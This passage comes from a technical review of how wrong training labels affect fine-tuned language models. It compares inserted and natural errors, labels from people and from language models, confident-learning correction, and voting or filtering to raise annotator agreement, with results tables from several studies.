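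LoRA's effect on the finished model's accuracy is less clear. The theorem offers no protection with 3,000 examples, which is well below the limit at rank 8, and Steele did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (Li and Sen, 2026) compared the two on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, with 40% of the labels flipped. Accuracy was 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% without it. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust at noise rates from 20% to 60%.

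### What happens when researchers insert errors

Khan and Misri corrupted their training labels at several rates and scored every model on clean test items. They also fine-tuned the model on clean subsets of different sizes, so they could express each loss in accuracy as a number of examples. Accuracy was 74.3% with 143 clean examples, 79.8% with 564, 84.8% with 1,413 and 86.9% with all 2,818. The equivalent clean examples for a model trained on corrupted labels are the number of clean examples that would give the same accuracy, estimated from these results.

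| Wrong labels among 2,818 | Accuracy | Loss in points | Equivalent clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – | 2,818 |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 0.2 | Too close to the clean score to estimate |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 3.4 | 1,098 (39%) |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 8.7 | about 440 (16%) |
| 20%, easily confused classes | 79.4% | 7.4 | 455 (16%) |

The 39% is close to the 36% that the formula gives for two classes, but the match is mostly a coincidence, because most of the questions had between three and twelve possible answers. For those, the formula gives 49% to 61%, or roughly 55% over the whole set. If the single run is typical, the random errors did more harm than the formula suggests. The 95% interval for that run's accuracy, 81.1% to 85.6%, corresponds to roughly 26% to 58% of the examples, which includes both the 36% and the 55%. At 40% noise, the two-class formula is clearly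 wrong for this task. It implies that the whole set is equivalent to 113 clean examples, fewer than the smallest clean subset, but the model trained on the noisy set scored almost four points higher than the one trained on that subset.

Errors between easily confused classes did more harm than the formula predicts. Each mislabelled example got one fixed wrong answer, so only two labels compete for any class and the two-class value of 36% should apply. The measured value was 16%, and the upper end of the interval for that run was only about 29%. One likely reason is that the wrong labels fell on answers the model already separated poorly, where a few errors can move the boundary. Khan and Misri chose the confusable answers from the mistakes clean models made on the test items, which may have exaggerated the harm. They also had no run with a fixed but unrelated wrong answer, so they could not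 tell whether the harm came from the consistency of the errors or the similarity of the classes.

Label errors also reduce accuracy more when there is less data to spare. With half of the examples, 20% random errors lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, compared with 3.4 for the full set, although the share of clean examples that would give the same accuracy was similar, at 34%. The clean curve is nearly flat between 2,108 and 2,818 examples, so the full set can lose a good part of its value without much loss of accuracy. This is probably why 10% random errors had almost no effect, though the interval for that run is consistent with a loss of up to 1.7 points.

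Li and Sen tested GPT-2, Alibaba's Qwen2 (half a billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion) on three tasks. In one, judging whether reviews were positive, they flipped the labels of 20%, 30% or 40% of the 10,000 training examples. In the other two, answering questions about a passage and translating from English to French, they replaced the right answer with an unrelated one.

| Task and model | Clean | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
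|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (accuracy), GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Reviews, Llama 2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions (F1), GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions, Llama 2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

The translation scores of the two larger models barely changed. Swapped answers in written tasks have different effects from wrong class labels, so the review task is the better guide to how wrong class labels affect a model.

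Two of the rows for Llama 2 are hard to explain as a response to noise. Its accuracy on reviews was higher with 30% of the labels wrong than with none, and its score on questions fell by 33 points at 30% noise, then recovered most of the loss at 40%. Li and Sen retrained Llama 2 on the reviews at 40% noise with three other seeds. The accuracies were 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, a spread of more than 68 points, while the same seeds on clean labels gave 94.5%, 94.5% and 94.0%.

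The formula helps explain this instability. At 40% noise, 10,000 two-class examples are equivalent to about 400 clean ones, and correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only three to two, so small differences in the order of the examples can change the result. A single run per noise level therefore can't show how much the noise lowers accuracy, especially at high rates, and most of the numbers in both tables come from single runs.

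Li and Sen report that GPT-2 scored 82.3% when they flipped 40% of the labels at random and 75.5% when they chose which examples to flip by their estimated influence on training. The table uses the second figure, so it may overstate the harm that random errors would do.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

Annotators' mistakes are not random, and experiments with more natural errors found that they hurt accuracy more than random ones. In an early comparison on BERT, Zhu and colleagues (2022) replaced 70% of the labels in a set of news articles with random ones from the other classes, and accuracy fell by only about 10%. On a small set of Hausa news headlines, where 50% of the labels were wrong, it fell by up to 35%. The Hausa labels came from simple rules, such as assigning the topic "Africa" to any text that mentions an African country. A model can learn a rule like that, including its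 mistakes, because the words that trigger it are in the text.

The type of error explains only part of the difference, however. The news set had 108,000 training examples and four classes, while the Hausa set had 2,045 examples and five classes. By the formula, 70% random errors reduce the news set to the equivalent of about 480 clean examples, still enough for BERT to do reasonably well. Random errors at the Hausa set's error rate would have reduced it to the equivalent of about 290, so the Hausa model would have lost accuracy even if its label errors had been random.

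Zhu and colleagues have better evidence in the training losses, which measure how far the model is from reproducing each label. When they stopped training, the inserted errors had clearly higher losses than the correct labels, so most of them could be identified from the losses alone. The wrong labels produced by rules were much harder to separate from the correct ones, which suggests that BERT was fitting both at similar speeds. This may also be why four methods for handling noisy labels barely helped. The best of them beat ordinary training with early stopping by less than 4 points with inserted errors and less than 1.5 points with rule-based ones.

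*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared real and simulated label errors on the same dataset, using models trained to find names in text. The simulated errors matched each set of real errors class by class. Models trained on simulated errors at first agreed more with the correct labels than with the noisy ones, whereas models trained on real errors fitted the wrong labels from the start. Early stopping relies on that early phase of agreement with the correct labels, so it probably helps less with real errors than experiments with simulated errors suggest.

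Natural errors seem to fall between random and fully systematic. Khan and Misri asked a language model from a different family to label their test items, and it disagreed with the gold labels on 3.5% of them. In the 33 disagreements over named options, it picked the easily confused answer 16 times, compared with about 9 expected from random picks among the wrong answers. If the training labels had a similar share of errors, Khan and Misri's results imply a loss of 0.1 points if the errors were random and 1.3 points if they were all between confusable classes. Both the gold labels and the second opinion came from language models, so these figures are weak evidence about human annotators.

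### How a model can be more accurate than its labels

A model can be more accurate than its training labels when the errors are random, because nothing in the text predicts a random error, so the model can't learn to repeat it on new examples. When Khan and Misri inserted 20% random errors, 80.6% of the training labels remained correct, and the model scored 83.5% on new items. With 40% random errors, the labels were 60.9% accurate and the model scored 78.1%. When the errors were between easily confused classes, the labels were again 80.6% accurate, but the model scored 79.4%.

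Pretraining also helps a model tolerate wrong labels. Khan and Misri's model got 69.4% of the items right before any fine-tuning, so the labels only had to improve on knowledge it already had. The word-count classifier, which starts with none, lost 19.5 points with 40% random label errors, more than twice as much as the pretrained model.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied the harder case in which the labels come from another model. They fine-tuned large models on labels from smaller, less accurate ones, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The large models often became more accurate than the small models that had supervised them. A small model tends to fail on particular kinds of item rather than at random, so the large model could have learned to copy its errors.

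With two classes, the large model's gain over its supervisor depends on the items where they disagree, since exactly one of them is right on each. If they disagree on 15% of items and the large model is right on two thirds of those, it gains 10 points of accuracy and loses 5, for a net gain of 5. A large model that copied every label would gain nothing. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for tasks with numerical outputs: under certain assumptions, the strong model can beat its weak teacher by at least the amount of their disagreement. It also finds that a better teacher gives a better student and that training too long on the weak labels makes the student overfit them.

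A developer can also use a trained model's predictions to improve its training set. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) studies a procedure that trains a model on noisy labels, replaces those labels with the model's predictions, and trains again. If the first model is more accurate than its labels, the second training set contains fewer errors than the original. But the remaining errors are the first model's, so they are more likely to follow a pattern, and a mistake that the annotators shared will usually remain.

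## Models trained on labels from different annotators, and on corrected labels

Experiments with inserted errors measure how a known share of wrong labels affects a model. In practice, developers choose between crowdworkers, students, experts and language models as annotators. Each source makes its own kinds of error, and few studies have trained the same models on labels from several sources for the same items.

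### Four groups label the same restaurant reviews

Donhauser and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, collecting four sets of labels for 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. Three crowdworkers labelled each sentence for the first set, and three students did so for the second. For the third, Gemma 3, a Google language model with 27 billion parameters, labelled each sentence five times, with 30 worked examples in its prompt. A majority vote decided the final labels in each of these three sets. For the fourth, a doctoral student with experience of the task checked and revised existing labels. Two experts independently labelled another 924 sentences as a test set and discussed their disagreements.

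In the easier of two tasks, annotators decide which of five topics a sentence judges (food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general) and whether each judgment is positive, negative or neutral. For "Great soup, slow waiter", they record food as positive and service as negative. In the harder task, they also mark the exact words being judged, here "soup" and "waiter", and a label is correct only if every part matches.

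The table shows results for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on each set of labels, averaged over five seeds. Agreement is the average F1 between pairs of annotators, with one annotator's labels treated as correct. For Gemma, it is the agreement between its own runs. The expert has no agreement figure because only one person labeled the data.

| Source of training labels | Agreement, easier task | Llama's F1, easier task | Agreement, harder task | Llama's F1, harder task |
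|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79.0 | 85.6 | 32.4 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63.4 | 85.7 | 50.5 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 97.2 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 66.2 |
| Expert | – | 86.4 | – | 71.5 |

On the easier task, the source of the labels hardly mattered. The students agreed with each other much less than the crowdworkers did, yet their labels trained an equally good model. Their low agreement comes mostly from the two students who marked unmentioned topics as "neutral". Agreement was between 82 and 85 in three of the five batches of sentences and about 51 in the other two, so each of those two batches probably had one such student. Agreement is calculated before the vote, so it includes these students' errors, but the other two students in the batch would have outvoted them. The merged student labels contain 61 "neutral" judgments, close to the expert's 56, so few of the errors reached the training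 set.

Voting was less helpful on the harder task. A student label survived only if at least two of the three students chose the same topic, the same sentiment and exactly the same words. If one annotator marks "waiter" and another "the slow waiter", the labels don't match and both can be dropped. The merged crowd set has 1,040 labels and the student set 1,092, compared with 1,426 from the expert. The crowd's labels therefore leave many opinions unmarked, and a model trained on them learns to leave out similar ones. Adding more sentences labelled in the same way would not remove this systematic error.

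The other systems show how much the result depends on the model. Two of them build on T5, an older and much smaller Google model. The last row is Gemma without fine-tuning, with 50 examples from each training set in its prompt.

| System, harder task | Crowdworkers | Students | Language model | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, Paraphrase method | 52.8 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| T5, multi-view prompting | 51.3 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
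| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 3, prompted | 58.6 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 |

All three fine-tuned models performed best when trained on the expert's labels and worst when trained on the crowd's. The gap was 6 points for Llama and 9 and 13 points for the two T5 models. Gemma's labels had by far the highest agreement, at 87.2, compared with 72.2 for the two experts who labelled the test set. But all three models did worse with Gemma's labels than with the expert's, and Llama did little better with them than with the crowd's. Gemma's agreement was between five runs of one model with one prompt, which probably share most of their errors.

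The design limits what we can conclude from these results. Each group produced only one set of labels, so the five seeds measure variation from training but not from the choice of annotators. Another fifteen crowdworkers might have done better or worse. The expert had worked on the original dataset, accepted 1,333 of its labels, revised 92 and removed 10. The expert row therefore describes a carefully made dataset after a light revision, and we don't know how an expert starting from scratch would have scored. The expert probably also shared habits with the test set's annotators, such as where to end a marked phrase, which would raise the score of any model that learned those habits. Gemma's best result came from examples that Gemma had labelled, which is weak evidence about the quality of those labels.

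The statistical evidence is also thin. On the harder task, Donhauser and colleagues found a significant overall difference between the crowd's labels and the students', and some differences for the two T5 models, but they list none for Llama. For some comparisons they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 with five runs per condition, because chance alone would make all five differences point the same way in 2 of 32 cases. The gold labels cover only the test sentences, so the accuracy of each training set is unknown, and the study cannot be used to estimate how much F1 changes with each point of label accuracy.

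### Labels from people and from language models

The Llama model scored 1.5 points lower on the easier task and 5.2 points lower on the harder one when it was trained on Gemma's labels instead of the expert's. The gap also grew with task difficulty in other studies.

In *LLMs as Data Annotators*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and Sperduti (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to find names and similar items in text. They trained it on labels from either people or one of five language models. On news text, where the items are mostly people, places and organisations, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 89.7 with the best model labels, 2.7 points lower than with human labels. The gap was 1.2 points for rare and newly coined names and 3.2 points for a corpus with eleven types of item. For soft skills in job adverts, the best model labels gave an F1 of 34.1, far below the result with human labels.

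These gaps are probably too small, because each uses whichever of many combinations of language model, prompt and number of examples scored best on the test set, while a developer would have to choose one in advance. With labels from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, the best scores on the same four datasets were 84.9, 44.4, 43.9 and 22.9. The language models also relied on human labels, since their prompts included examples from the 30% of the training data that kept them.

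Labels from small models can reduce accuracy much more. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained RoBERTa on gold labels and on labels from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each figure is the average accuracy of five runs.

| Task | Gold labels | Labels from the 7B model | Labels from the 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
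| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| Product categories | 96.3 | 92.7 | 66.1 |
| Political positions in party manifestos | 83.6 | 71.5 | 66.0 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 91.1 | 83.9 | 86.9 |

Both labelling models were small even then, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to current ones, but the pattern of the errors is more informative. On the manifestos and the tweets, Qwen did worst on the rare classes, and so did the RoBERTa models trained on its labels. The trained models also varied more between training runs. On the manifestos, five models trained on gold labels with different seeds all gave the same answer for 82% of the test items, compared with 30% for models trained on the 7B model's labels.

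Lu and Smith express the limit that a labelling model's systematic errors set as a formula. If P is the true probability of each label given the text, Pₛ the probability that the language model assigns it, and P̂ what the trained classifier learns, then the classifier's expected error is roughly

KL(P ‖ Pₛ) + E[KL(Pₛ ‖ P̂)]

where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. More training data shrinks only the second term, the classifier's distance from its teacher, and not the first, the teacher's distance from the truth. Their classifiers stopped improving earlier on model labels than on gold ones, as the formula would predict.

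Two studies from 2026 show that the quality of the human labels matters as much as that of the language model. The first, *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026), had good human labels. Two people with cybersecurity expertise judged whether each of 2,000 tweets described a concrete threat. Their kappa was 0.89, and the researchers dropped the 103 tweets on which they disagreed. Meta's Llama 3.3 then labelled 11,451 other tweets. The researchers trained four models on 1,497 human labels and on the same number of Llama's, and the human labels gave an F1 2.9 to 3.3 points higher on 400 held-out tweets. Training on all of Llama's labels reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points.

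On a sample of 400 tweets with gold labels, Llama was right 90% of the time, so its training labels were about 10 points less accurate than the human ones, which were correct by definition. This lowered F1 by about 3 points, or 0.3 points for each point of label accuracy lost. That rate is between the 0.17 and 0.37 from the experiment with inserted random and systematic errors, although F1 and accuracy are not quite the same scale. Adding all 11,451 model-generated labels to the 1,497 human ones gave three of the four models a lower average F1 than the human labels alone.

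*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) used much less reliable human labels. Six crowdworkers judged whether German TikTok comments expressed hostility towards immigrants, a question on which people often differ. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.47. About 22% of the test comments were hostile, so if the crowdworkers' errors were independent and equally common in both classes, that kappa implies that about one label in eight was wrong. Each of the 3,800 training comments had only one crowdworker's label, so majority voting could not remove those errors. The test labels were majority votes of three or six people.

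The researchers fine-tuned four models on the 3,800 comments with ten seeds each. F1, averaged over the two classes and the four models, was 73.2 with human labels, 73.9 with labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 71.0 with labels from Qwen3.5. Training on GPT-5.2's labels for 24,774 comments raised the average to 75.0, but one of the four models did better when trained on the 3,800 human labels. GPT-5.2 therefore matched single crowdworkers on a subjective task, a lower standard than the agreed expert labels in the cybersecurity study. The researchers had also used GPT-5.2 to choose which comments people would label, so the sample was not independent of the model.

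The wording of the question affected both human annotators and models. When annotators in a pilot decided in one step whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.175. Asking first whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrays them negatively, produced the higher agreement in the main study. The same change to GPT-5.2's prompt raised the F1 of models trained on 3,800 of its labels by 1.8 to 5.0 points.

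Models with similar F1 scores made different errors. Models trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their mistakes. For models trained on the larger sets of language model labels, the share was 11% to 30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% with labels from Qwen3.5. Since random label errors tend to lower a model's confidence, this suggests that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 made more systematic labeling errors than people did. GPT-5.2, for instance, labeled comments about border control hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. A moderation team that reviews only uncertain cases would miss more of the mistakes made by models trained on GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5 labels.

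Two other comparisons are less decisive. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) trained models to match text to accounting rules, using either 1,616 pairs validated by people or 4,930 pairs on which three language models agreed. Human labels worked better for rules that appeared in training and model labels for new rules, but the confidence intervals overlapped in every comparison. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), extra training data labeled by a language model gave better results than the same kind of data labeled by people in 12 of 18 test cases. If the two sources were equally good and the cases independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time.

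### How confident learning finds wrong labels

A developer who already has labels can try to correct them instead of buying new ones. Confident learning, the method with which Northcutt and colleagues searched well-known test sets for errors, uses a classifier to find labels that look wrong:

1. Split the dataset into, say, five parts. Train a classifier on four of them and have it predict the probability of each class for the items in the fifth. Repeat this for each part, so that every item gets a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
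2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives the class on items that carry its label.
3. For each item, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable one. This is the item's likely true class.
4. Count how often each given label goes with each likely true class. Where the two differ, flag the item as a possible error.
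5. Rank the flagged items by the probability that the classifier gives to their current label, lowest first. Then remove them, give them the classifier's label, or send them to a person.

The separate thresholds account for a classifier being more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 90% for "acceptable" and 60% for "abusive", because the classifier is rarely sure that a message is abusive. If the classifier gives a message labelled "abusive" an 85% chance of being acceptable, the method keeps the label, because 85% is below 90%. But it flags a message labelled "acceptable" with a 65% chance of being abusive, because 65% is above 60%.

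The method relies on the classifier disagreeing with the wrong labels. If the annotators made the same mistake on every similar item, the classifier learns the mistake from the other four parts and repeats it, so the method misses the error. The method also flags correct labels on difficult items that the classifier misjudges, which is one reason only about half of the test labels that Northcutt and colleagues flagged proved wrong.

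### Removing or relabelling the flagged items

A preprint from August 2026 describes one of the larger experiments on what happens after suspect labels are flagged. The experiment began with a check of the detection method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with errors inserted at rates from 10% to 40%. With 25% of the labels wrong, the F1 for finding the errors was 51.6 when they were random and 42.6 when they depended on the class of the image. With 40% wrong, the scores were 60.5 and 48.2. At an F1 of 51.6, if the method flagged as many items as there were errors, removing all the flagged items would cut the noise rate only from 25% to about 16%, and nearly half of the discarded labels would have been correct.

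The main experiment used five text datasets and three classifiers: a linear classifier based on word counts, RoBERTa, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each pairing of dataset and classifier had nine treatments: leaving the data unchanged, removing 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the flagged items, or relabelling the same percentages. This made 135 conditions. The share of flagged items ranged from almost none to 54.7%.

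On Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars, the method flagged 33.9% of the labels. Removing all of them raised F1 from 54.4 to 80.3 for the linear classifier, from 60.2 to 71.4 for DistilBERT, and from 63.1 to 74.6 for RoBERTa. According to the preprint, simple classifiers overtake more flexible ones once a moderately noisy dataset is clean, because flexible models fit more of the noise.

A simpler explanation is that the test became easier. The experiment scored each classifier by cross-validation on the treated dataset, so the flagged reviews were removed from the test items too, as also happened when Ying and Thomas cleaned BANKING77. The classifier that flagged them was also a linear classifier based on word counts, and it mostly flagged reviews that such a classifier gets wrong. Out of every 100 reviews, the linear classifier gets about 54 right. If the 34 flagged reviews all come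 from the ones it gets wrong, it is right on 54 of the remaining 66, or 82%. It could therefore have reached 80.3 without learning anything from the cleaner training data. RoBERTa and DistilBERT make somewhat different mistakes, so removing the linear classifier's failures would help them less, and they did improve less.

Automatic correction failed for other reasons on the other datasets. In a collection of 150 kinds of customer request, the method flagged 3.7% of the labels. Removing the flagged examples helped all three classifiers, but relabelling them lowered the scores of RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and the scores fell further as more were relabelled. The linear classifier probably often chose the wrong replacement label because it had 150 classes to choose from. In a set of artificially generated support tickets, the method flagged 54.7% of the labels, and no treatment raised any classifier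 above an F1 of 28.1. Guessing among the five classes would give about 20. Those labels seem to have had almost no connection with the text, so no method could have recovered much.

Lu and Smith compared two ways of choosing which of the 7B model's labels to replace with gold ones. Replacing the labels the model was least certain about lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks and raised it little, if at all, on the fourth. Replacing the labels that changed when the prompt contained different examples worked much better. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 81.6% on the manifestos and from 83.9% to 89.2% on the tweets, closing 84% and 73% of the gap to the accuracy reached with gold labels. The two methods may have replaced different numbers of labels, which could explain part of the difference.

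### Correcting training labels and correcting test labels

Nahum and colleagues measured the effects of correcting training labels and test labels separately. In one experiment, they corrected training labels automatically and scored the resulting models on expert-checked test labels. In the other, they kept the same models and compared their scores before and after experts corrected the test labels.

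The researchers took training examples from the same four factual consistency datasets they had searched for label errors. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, a Google model, judged each example under four different prompts, and the researchers averaged their probabilities to get a confidence score. They flagged an example when this score favoured the opposite label with a confidence above a chosen threshold. They then fine-tuned Microsoft's DeBERTa after either removing the flagged examples or flipping their labels. They measured the models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen consistent example higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one.

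Correction improved the models more as the threshold rose. At a threshold of 95%, which flagged about 9% of the examples, flipping the flagged labels and removing the flagged examples both significantly beat training on the original labels, and flipping worked better than removal. The largest gain was 4%. Flipping the labels of the same number of randomly chosen examples, or removing those examples, brought no such gain.

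A high threshold works better because the models' flags were right more often when their confidence was high. In the samples that experts checked, the language models disagreed with the original label on about 28% of examples, averaged over the four datasets, but only about 13% of the labels were wrong. Flipping every disputed label would have corrected 13 labels in every 100 and spoiled 15. Above 95% confidence, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. Flipping only those disputed labels, which make up 9 in every 100 labels, corrects at least 6 and spoils at most 3, a net improvement in label accuracy of about 3 points.

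A gain of up to 4% from 3 points of label accuracy is far more than one would expect from the inserted-error experiments. Part of the gain may come from how the test labels were made. Experts reviewed a test label only when the language models disagreed with it. Because there were only two possible labels, every correction changed the label to the one the models had chosen. DeBERTa was trained on labels flipped by the same models, so it may have learned some of their judgment as well as the correct labels. The training set was also small, with at most 840 examples from each dataset, and noise does more harm in small datasets.

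The second experiment involved no retraining. The table shows the ROC AUC of six of the nine systems on the same 640 test examples.

| System | Original test labels | Corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| PaLM 2, prompted | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B (v0.2), prompted | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| DeBERTa with earlier training on a related task, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.91 |

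The prompted models' scores rose by up to 15%, while those of both fine-tuned models fell. Ordinary DeBERTa dropped from second place among the nine to eighth. The rise for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 is partly a result of the method, because their combined outputs were used to choose which labels experts would review. Llama 3 and Mistral were not used in that selection and improved by similar amounts, so most of the gain is probably real. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* found a similar contrast between large language models and specialised systems.

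The fine-tuned models' scores fell because the models had learned from the original labels, which marked too many examples as inconsistent. Of the test examples whose original label was wrong, 58% were consistent, but DeBERTa classified only 36% of these examples as consistent, about the same share as in the rest of the data. The original test labels contained the same mistakes, so DeBERTa's original score counted those mistakes as correct answers.

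## What happens to the model when agreement is raised

In the restaurant study, the students' low agreement on the easier task did little harm to the trained model, but most developers who see low agreement will still want to raise it. They can write clearer guidelines and train the annotators, merge several labels into one by vote or adjudication, discard items the annotators disagree on, or replace several annotators with one person or model. Each method changes the training data differently.

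Suppose 1,000 messages fall into two classes. Every annotator labels 800 easy messages correctly. On the other 200, each annotator is right 60% of the time, independently of the others.

| What the developer does | Raw agreement | Messages kept | Hard messages kept | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one label per message | 90% | 1,000 | 200 | 92% |
| Writes guidelines that raise accuracy on hard messages to 80% | 94% | 1,000 | 200 | 96% |
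| Imposes a simple rule that is right on 60% of hard messages | 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 92% |
| Takes the majority of three labels | 91% (between two such votes) | 1,000 | 200 | 93% |
| Keeps only messages on which three people agree | 100% | 856 | 56 | 98.5% |
| Hires one person | Nothing to compare | 1,000 | 200 | 92% |

The simple rule produces perfect agreement but doesn't improve accuracy, and it turns scattered errors into a pattern that a model can learn. Keeping only the messages that all annotators labeled the same way raises accuracy by 6.5 points, mostly by removing hard messages. Of the 56 hard messages that remain, nearly a quarter have the wrong label.

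### Clearer guidelines and trained annotators

Guidelines help most when annotators disagree because the question is unclear. With the German TikTok comments, for example, splitting the question in two helped both the annotators and GPT-5.2.

Training annotators is less reliable. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 students studied a theory of evaluative language for a semester, then labelled sentences from TED talks as expressing emotion, ethical judgement or aesthetic appreciation. They still did not reach high agreement. None was a native English speaker, and the class had no time to discuss disagreements, so a better-resourced course might have worked.

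Two trials from 2021 varied the annotation procedure and then trained models on the resulting data. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to four groups that wrote multiple-choice questions about a passage. The baseline group only wrote questions, and a second group also justified each one. The other two groups took a tutorial and then went through three rounds of feedback and selection. Experts judged the work in one of these groups, and mostly other crowdworkers judged it in the other. Each of the four groups produced about 1,500 questions.

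Other workers then answered the questions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81 for the baseline and 0.67 for the group with expert feedback, the lowest of the four. The writers with expert feedback had produced harder questions. Even on questions where all the workers gave the same answer, the gap between people and a RoBERTa model was 13.9 points for the expert group and 7.0 for the baseline.

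Nangia and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on each set and tested it on the other three to see whether the harder questions were also better training data. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Tested on questions from | Trained on baseline | Trained on justified | Trained on crowd feedback | Trained on expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 88.2 | 87.4 | 87.8 |
| Justified | 84.9 | – | 85.3 | 84.9 |
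| Crowd feedback | 81.6 | 83.2 | – | 81.7 |
| Expert feedback | 80.6 | 81.2 | 81.7 | – |

Scores within each row vary by at most 1.6 points. However, a RoBERTa model trained only on RACE, an existing set of exam questions, scored between 81.3% and 88.8% on the same four sets. The new questions seem to have added almost nothing to accuracy, whoever wrote them, so the trial had little chance of detecting a difference in their quality.

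Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, ran a similar comparison on natural language inference. Workers read a text and wrote one statement that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. After each weekly round, linguists searched the data for shortcuts, such as words that gave away the label, then banned those words and paid bonuses for harder constructions. A third group could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

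Agreement again fell as the data improved, from a kappa of 0.71 in the baseline group to 0.64 and 0.63 in the two groups with linguists. A model that saw only the written statement, without the text, guessed the label correctly less often in the linguists' data, which means their data contained fewer shortcuts. Models trained on the linguists' data also did better on parts of a test designed to catch reliance on shared words, but the difference was significant only for a model that had already trained on a larger inference dataset. On two outside test sets, the source of the training data made little difference.

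Both trials changed what people wrote as well as how they labelled it. Both also used RoBERTa with at most 15,000 training examples per group, so they are weak evidence about current models. But they do show that a better procedure can lower agreement by producing harder items.

### Majority votes and adjudication

Voting keeps every item, but it helps least on the hard ones, which need the most help. In the example above, it raises accuracy on the hard messages only from 60% to 65%. An adjudicator who knows more than the annotators can do better, but every contested label then reflects that person's interpretation.

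Majority voting can even reduce accuracy when many annotators are unreliable. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, fine-tuned Flan-T5 on crowdworkers' ratings of Wikipedia comments as toxic, neutral or healthy. The 250-million-parameter model reached 70.8% accuracy when it trained on every worker's label separately and 66.6% when it trained on the majority label. Half of the workers in this experiment came from the bottom of the accuracy ranking, so unreliable workers often won the vote.

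### Discarding contested items

Keeping only unanimous items can discard much of a dataset and change its balance of labels. In HateXplain, three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found some disagreement on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, workers disagreed on 68% of posts where the majority label was offensive, 51% where it was hateful and 36% where it was normal. Dropping every contested post would therefore cut the offensive share from 28% to 18% and raise the normal share from 41% to 52%. A model trained on the remaining posts would see few of the borderline cases that a moderation team most needs it to handle.

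Dropping the contested posts from the test set as well would inflate the score, as dropping the flagged queries probably did for BANKING77. A BERT model trained on majority labels classified 80% of the unanimous test posts correctly but only 58% of the contested ones, or 69% overall.

### One annotator instead of several

When one person labels everything, there are no disagreements between annotators to show which cases are disputed. Imamovic and colleagues found that language models matched a single trained linguist's labels better than they matched the students' labels. With only one expert, the researchers could not tell how much of the students' disagreement was error and how much reflected other defensible readings.

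Replacing human annotators with a model can shift the boundary between classes while leaving the average score almost unchanged. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller Arabic models fine-tuned on the human labels had fairly close F1 scores. But Terra flagged religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about gender roles as sexist, while the fine-tuned models missed implied sexism. Giving Terra the annotators' definition reduced but did not eliminate the over-flagging. A model trained on Terra's labels would probably over-flag too.

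### Disagreement that is not error

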